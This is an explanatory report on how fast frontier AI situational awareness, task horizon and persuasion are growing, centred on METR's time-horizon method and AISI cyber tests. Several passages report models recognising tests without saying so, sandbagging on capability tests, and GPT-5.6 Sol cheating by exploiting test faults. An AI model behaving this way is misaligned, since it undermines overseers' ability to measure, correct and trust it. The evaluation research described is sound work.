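# Situational awareness, task horizon and persuasion in frontier AI models: how fast each is growing and how far the measurements can be compared

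## What are the three abilities, and what does each measurement count?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They write text, program computers and answer questions in most subjects. Developers, governments and independent researchers test each new generation for abilities that could make a model dangerous, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against the wishes of the people running it. Three of these abilities often serve as warning signs: a model's ability to know what it is and when people are testing it, to complete long tasks alone, and to change people's minds.

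Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from a test of OpenAI's model o3. The testers gave o3 a checklist of unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. In its chain of thought, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, o3 wrote that the tasks made no sense and that this might be a clue that it was being tested. Recognising that one is being tested is a part of situational awareness that researchers call evaluation awareness. The report defines the ability purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so the word "awareness" here implies nothing about inner experience.

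*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical long task from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help. The task starts with some data files and a few examples of the same data in another format. The job is to work out the conversion rules from the examples and write a program that applies them. This takes skilled people 56 minutes.

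In a persuasion experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, either a person or an AI model, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted about 14 minutes.

### Where the grouping comes from

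*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, including the three covered here: situational awareness, long-horizon planning, and persuasion and manipulation. The other six are deception, political strategy, attacking computer systems, acquiring weapons, building new AI systems, and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its local environment and keeps itself running elsewhere. Its writers worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

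They worried about different items for different reasons. Persuasion is useful to anyone who wants influence over people, including a human with bad intentions. Situational awareness would mostly help a misaligned system, one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend, to evade their oversight. They also expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, which is a good reason to track these three together. A model that can work alone for a week, tell when somebody is checking and persuade a supervisor is a more serious risk than a model with only one of those skills.

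TakeOverBench, a website from two organisations that campaign on AI risk, uses the list's nine headings to sort public test results. The 2026 list by Bengio and colleagues also includes situational awareness and persuasion, with "agentic capabilities" roughly replacing long-horizon planning. Both lists are presented as incomplete.

The abilities on the 2023 list are broader than what the available measurements cover. Shevlane and colleagues include adapting to adversaries and coping with novel settings in many fields under long-horizon planning, while METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software work with clear instructions. Their entry on persuasion includes convincing people of untrue beliefs and getting them to act unethically, but the large experiments mostly concern ordinary political opinions. Their description of situational awareness includes knowing who has administrative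 access to the model's servers. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines it more narrowly, as a model knowing that it is a model and being able to recognise whether it is in training, in testing or in use. A rising score is therefore stronger evidence about some of these abilities than about others.

### What each measurement counts

A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A model with a 50% task horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing work that takes a skilled person two hours, but it may well finish in a fraction of that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they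 complete. METR doesn't count a series of separate short jobs as a long task, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

Situational awareness is commonly measured in two ways. The first is the share of questions about itself and its circumstances that a model answers correctly. The Situational Awareness Dataset, for example, contains over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). The second is the share of tests that a model recognises as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models distinguish transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of real use. The real-use transcripts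 are essential because a model that labelled every conversation a test would recognise all the tests without any skill. Scores of this kind also need to be compared with chance, because random guessing gets half of a set of two-way questions right on average.

Persuasion experiments count points on an opinion scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion, after the conversation, between the people the AI tried to persuade and a control group of similar people randomly assigned to go without the treatment. If the first group averages 60 on the 0 to 100 scale and the control group averages 52, the effect is 8 percentage points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a great deal, so this does not mean that 8% of people changed their minds.

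The measured effect also depends on the control group. In the 2026 experiments, control participants also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic, so the comparison removes the effects of talking to a chatbot and answering the same question twice. Some experiments measure behaviour instead of opinion, and Hackenburg and colleagues ended theirs by recording real donations to a charity.

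These units also have different limits. Hours of work can grow indefinitely, but a share of correct answers stops at 100%, and a person whose agreement is already 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points. Comparing their growth rates therefore requires converting the units first.

### The models and the tests

A model is a program that turns an input into an output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results of each action back to it. A task horizon therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, while multiple-choice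 questions can test the model alone.

Developers build models in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. This stage takes the most computation. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, partly by rewarding desirable outputs. A newer model can differ from an older one in either stage, so we can't tell from a higher score alone which stage produced it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) separated the two by giving identical post-training to openly available models of different sizes.

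A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, so researchers can use it to compare models released years apart. Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Li and colleagues found that prompts selected because they worked well on one model can leave another scoring near chance. A benchmark is saturated when its tasks have become too easy to tell the best models apart. A difference between 97% and 98% may then reflect a few badly written questions more than any difference in skill. Shevlane and colleagues recommended tests with a wide range of difficulty so that progress stays visible as models approach a possible danger point.

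A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. It lets readers compare a model's result with human performance, but the comparison depends on who is in the group. METR's group is made up of professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average and are new to the project behind each task. When Kwa and colleagues timed different people on the same repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Work that takes the contractors an hour would therefore take the maintainers about 3 to 12 minutes. Baselines in persuasion research range from randomly chosen online workers to world champion debaters, so "better than humans" can mean very different things in different studies.

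Each of these figures is an estimate from a limited number of tasks or people, so researchers report a confidence interval to express the uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would produce a range containing the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the study. These intervals can be very wide. METR (2026) gives Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a task horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 2026 persuasion experiments, with roughly a thousand conversations for each group of human persuaders, have narrower intervals of about one and a half points either way. But those intervals cover only sampling error, not the uncertainty about whether paid participants in a text chat resemble voters or colleagues.

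### Level, speed and date

"How advanced is this ability?" can mean how strong the ability is now, how fast it is improving, or when it will pass a threshold people care about. Readers often mix up these meanings, but an ability can be advanced in one sense and not in another.

Speed of growth usually appears as a doubling time, the calendar time in which a steadily growing quantity becomes twice as large. Take an invented model family with a task horizon of one hour and a doubling time of six months. After six months the horizon is two hours, after a year four, and after eighteen months eight. If the threshold is a full working day of eight hours, the wait is three doublings. In general:

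*waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)*

The fastest-growing ability does not necessarily reach its threshold first. Suppose a second ability doubles only once a year but is already at half its threshold. It needs one doubling, so it reaches the threshold in twelve months, six months before the ability that doubles twice a year.

Under the formula, an error in the starting level shifts the date by the same amount however distant the threshold is. If the true starting level in the invented example were half an hour instead of an hour, the date would be one doubling time, or six months, later. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the threshold is further away. For a threshold of 167 hours, the month of human work that Kwa and colleagues use as a milestone, a doubling time of six months gives a wait of about 44 months starting from one hour, and a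 doubling time of four months gives about 30.

Researchers can sometimes measure how fast an ability is growing more reliably than its current level. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in the figure for any single model, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's estimate but barely changes the slope. Doubling times don't suit every measurement, though, since a test score of 60% cannot double.

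The threshold for danger is a choice, and some of the three abilities have a clearer reference point than others. For task horizon, a month of work is a convenient round figure, but there is no particular reason to think danger begins there. Persuasion can naturally be compared with that of skilled human persuaders. Situational awareness has no obvious reference point, and Bengio and colleagues say more generally that it remains difficult to judge when models become likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory countermeasures.

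### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish tests of dangerous capabilities, which assess whether a model could cause harm, from alignment evaluations, which assess whether it tends to do so. Bengio and colleagues keep this distinction and add the setting in which people use the model, because even a capable and badly behaved system can't do much damage without access to something important.

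Tests of task horizon and persuasion mainly measure ability, because the testers tell the agent to finish the job or the chatbot to change the participant's mind. A large persuasive effect under such instructions is little evidence of whether the chatbot would push an opinion on someone without being told to.

The two are easier to confuse with evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Counting how often a model mentions a test would miss nearly all of that ability. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition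 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities that vary independently.

Tendencies can still distort a measurement of ability. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. This is called sandbagging. A high score shows that a model can do the task, unless it exploited a loophole in the test. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have drawn it out badly, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

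## How fast is the length of tasks that AI can complete growing?

On METR's software tasks, the best models' 50% task horizon doubled about every six and a half months between 2019 and 2025, and closer to every four months from 2023 onwards. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found broadly similar rates in tests of hacking skill, but models are much further behind on some other kinds of work. Nearly all of these figures come from one method, developed by METR, and several of its steps involve choices that could reasonably have been made differently.

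### How METR times people

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a script. Another 97 come from the HCAST collection and take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a mistake in the input files for a molecular simulation. The last seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. The tasks mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

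METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times as its length. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the task lengths by about 25%.

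Only successful attempts count towards a task's measured length, and people failed 272 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR leaves out the failures because many had little to do with the difficulty of the task. But someone who works for six hours without finishing needs more than six hours for the task, so leaving out failures probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for the 21 tasks that had no usable times.

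The length assigned to each task is a rough estimate. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that one person finished in two hours could easily have a true length of 40 minutes or six hours. These errors affect the estimated growth rate less, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000.

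### From passes and failures to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current practice. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. For tasks that produce a score instead, METR sets the pass mark at a human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours. Many tasks are variations on the same problem, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks.

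Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. For each model, METR's software finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because the formula uses logarithms of time, going from 10 to 20 minutes changes the exponent as much as going from 10 to 20 hours.

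The same formula is easier to use when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β*

Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On a half-hour task, *h ÷ t* is 4, so the odds are four to one and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. On an eight-hour task the odds are one to four, or 20%. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. For any chosen success rate *p*, the horizon is:

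*horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)*

If the slope were 0.6 instead of 1, the 50% horizon would still be two hours but the 80% horizon would drop to about 12 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they complete shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

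The 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from the same fitted two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is a useful guide to how hard an agent will find it, but it leaves much of the difference in difficulty unexplained.

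### The seven-month trend

METR first published its trend in March 2025, reporting that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on that scale means a constant doubling time.

The first and last models on the trend line give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The best model at the time of publication, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. That is nearly 11 doublings in six years, or one about every 6.7 months.

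A later version of the paper, which adds OpenAI's o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues obtained the interval by repeating the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the growth rate. METR also tried fitting linear growth and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date, but both fitted the data much worse than steady doubling.

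The researchers read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed. Of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1, released about a year later, failed this way in 2 of 32 cases. One would expect better recovery from mistakes to matter on long tasks, where there are more chances to go wrong. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

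Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend held beyond their own tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the 70-day figure is too short. The human times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for engineers who already know the code somewhat, and those estimates seem to be too low, especially for the easiest repairs. This would understate the weaker models' horizons and so overstate the growth.

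The researchers also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that real work often has and test tasks often lack, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The horizons are therefore not exact measures of how much ordinary work models can do, but these results give little reason to think that progress has been slower on messier software tasks.

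### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, METR was running out of tasks that were hard for the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. The number of HCAST tasks rose from 97 to 157, the number of RE-Bench tasks fell from seven to five, and the 66 very short tasks stayed.

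The new tasks barely changed the long-run trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports METR's revised doubling time as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days for the period since 2023 (interval 107 to 161). Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year at the first rate and nearly sevenfold at the second. The 196-day average includes the fast recent years, so growth before 2023 must have been slower than that.

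Other evidence points to a speed-up, though not to exactly the same date. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model ability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the index's best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons by 40% in October 2024. Around that time, developers began to put more effort into reinforcement learning and to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

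The size of the speed-up is less certain than the long-run trend. METR has only estimates of how long most of its longer tasks take humans, and the horizons of recent models depend heavily on those tasks. As METR acknowledges, recent progress would look faster than it was if researchers consistently overestimated these times, and slower if they underestimated them.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the model's horizon was overestimated. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

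The table gives 50% horizons on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The last three rows show corrected values with 95% intervals, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026. The other rows show rounded values from before the correction.

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6 minutes |
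| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 11 minutes |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 38 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) |
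| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) |

METR has since published horizons for newer models, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of eleven, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, but the growth rate is much less uncertain because the error is spread over so many doublings. The doubling time over the same period would be 5.5 months if the true horizon were 5.3 hours, and 3.6 months if it were 60.6 hours.

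The 80% horizons of the newest models are much shorter, at about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled to 12 hours while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6, flatter than was typical for earlier models. This may be partly a statistical effect, since a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole curve. Still, the 12-hour figure is a poor guide to how much work an agent can do dependably.

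### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models on its own tasks since November 2023. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and the best models of mid-2025 succeeded more than 40% of the time. This fits reasonably well with METR's horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 and two hours for o3, although AISI used experts' estimates of task length rather than timing people. These success rates can't be compared directly with METR's doubling time of 131 days.

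AISI's cybersecurity results can be compared more closely with METR's because they use the same method. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The length of tasks that models completed with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and described this as an upper bound, so growth may have been faster.

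AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a newer estimate of the doubling time, 4.7 months, from February 2026. The estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and uses the 80% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. Leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over the same period.

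Two models released after the February estimate, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them.

These results also depend on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for each agent. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI kept the limit fixed so that it could compare older and newer models fairly. The limit is low, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In a separate study, AISI found that raising such limits changes both how capable the best models appear and how fast they appear to improve. A doubling time measured under a tight limit may therefore differ from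 one measured under a generous limit, even for the same models and tasks.

The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research has applied METR's method to hacking tasks, with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months measured from 2024. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, with a limit of two million tokens, has a 50% horizon of around three hours, a quarter of METR's figure for software work.

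METR, AISI and Lyptus all find faster growth in recent years than over the longer period. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because they share a method and tested many of the same models. But they used different tasks, so the speed-up is unlikely to come from a quirk of METR's task collection.

### Other kinds of work

Software is something of a best case for AI progress, because developers work hard to improve their models' programming skills and a computer can check most of the results, which makes the tasks convenient for reinforcement learning. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses nine existing benchmarks to examine whether horizons are also growing outside software.

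METR based this comparison on published scores rather than new tests, and combined them with whatever information it could find about how long the questions take people. Where that information was limited, METR made assumptions. For a mathematics contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Several benchmarks had only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope, so METR used the average slope from its own tasks. The results are much rougher than METR's main trend.

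Task horizons are growing at similar rates across domains, but their lengths differ widely. As of mid-2025, horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that required using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at about the same pace. At a doubling time of four months, a 50-fold gap takes nearly two years to close, and METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. Difficulty clicking accurately may explain some of the gap. In one of these benchmarks, 75% of the failures its creators examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks.

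Growth was slowest in self-driving, where METR estimated that Tesla's software took about 20 months to double the distance or time it could drive between failures. Horizons can be far shorter in physical work. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A horizon makes no sense for tasks whose difficulty depends little on their length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that gentle decline continued, success would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. This hardly means that the model could do 1,000 minutes of human work, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, METR likewise found no significant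 relation between a job's price and how often o1 succeeded.

METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But apart from driving, all of its evidence came from benchmarks, and people tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect AI to acquire soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills these benchmarks mostly leave out.

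### What a horizon does not measure

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are how long a person would take to do the task, not how long an agent can run. Agents are faster than people partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go where a person would build it step by step.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of somebody's job, or any particular share of it. METR compares its tasks to work for a new employee or a freelancer, and a program can check the results. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing work that only a person can judge. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the overall quality of their work than when it used automatic tests.

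The horizon is also a poor guide to what people can safely hand over to AI. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR can't measure 99% horizons with its current tasks. It would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If errors in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

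Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI takes over. An agent with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To estimate the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves.

It is also unclear what very long horizons would mean. Most projects that take months involve several people, while METR's tasks are for one worker. A three-year horizon could describe an agent that completes a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback. METR has no tasks in which an agent talks to a person as it works, so its data can't distinguish between the two.

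## Can the task horizon of the newest models still be measured?

The task horizon of the newest models can be measured only roughly. By May 2026 the best models were passing so many of METR's tasks that their few failures revealed little about where their limits were. Outside researchers then began to re-examine METR's older data, and in November METR published results on longer tasks. The problems that they and METR have found mostly concern how long the horizons are, and much less how fast they have grown.

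### The 16-hour ceiling

On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at METR's recent doubling time of 131 days. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours falls well inside the interval.

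Most of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are very easy for a model that can do a day's work, so they give little information about its 50% horizon. The most informative tasks are those the model passes about half the time. For a logistic curve, the information that one attempt gives about the curve's position is proportional to *p × (1 − p)*, where *p* is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.02 when the model succeeds 98% of the time, so an attempt at a very easy task gives about a thirteenth as much information.

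Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the collection has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long people take on the long ones. For these reasons, Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Once a model passes most of those too, the results still put a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit, because the collection has no tasks hard enough that the model consistently fails them.

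METR's researchers have defended comparisons between models despite the wide intervals. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and every model attempts the same ones. If the long tasks suit AI, every model's horizon is overestimated, so the differences between models are more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest. This argument is reasonable for models in the middle of the range but weaker near the ceiling, where two models of different ability may both pass nearly every task.

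Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. Collecting human completion times for only some of the existing tasks took several researcher-years. Work that takes a person more than 16 hours is also rarely self-contained, so it is difficult to turn into a fair test. METR and Epoch AI built one set of long tasks, MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate an existing program, but models seem to have solved part of it while it was still in development. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task that Epoch AI believes would take a human engineer weeks.

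### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids instead of solving the task as intended. The model's measured task horizon depends heavily on how one scores those attempts.

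| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the choice of scoring rule alone makes a difference of about 20 months of progress.

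METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust, and each has an evident flaw. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Taken at face value, 11.3 hours would place GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, which came out four months before the test. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five and a half years of full-time work.

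Prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different cheating rate, and therefore a different horizon, from the same model. If newer models cheat more than older ones, METR's usual rule lowers the newer models' horizons most and makes growth look slower than it is.

METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That is reasonable for a risk assessment, but the conclusion is not new evidence that the trend continued, because METR had assumed that it did.

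OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication because METR had seen confidential information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curves as if it knew exactly how long each task takes a person. In a March 2026 research note, it examined the effect of errors in those times. Some tasks with long listed times are actually shorter and easier, and some with short listed times are actually longer. These errors weaken the measured link between length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. As with METR's curve-fitting mistake, the flatter curve makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too high.

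METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The same correction would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%.

An error that inflates only the newest horizons also makes growth look faster, but not by much. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 30% lower than measured and the figure for GPT-4 were right, the doubling time between the two would be 5.0 months instead of 4.7. If it were 60% lower, the doubling time would be 5.7 months.

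A pseudonymous analyst reached a similar conclusion by another route. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves moved a good deal more:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.
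- Taking account of the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 131 days it shifts the predicted date for reaching any given horizon by about five months.

One possible exception is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. The times on those tasks would then be too short compared with the times on easier ones, which would compress the upper end of the scale and understate growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

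### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's curve also treats every tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models:

*log-odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ t)*

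The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of success. Here *a* is the model's ability, *β* is the slope as before, and *f* converts the human time *t* into difficulty for AI. METR assumes that *f* is a straight line.

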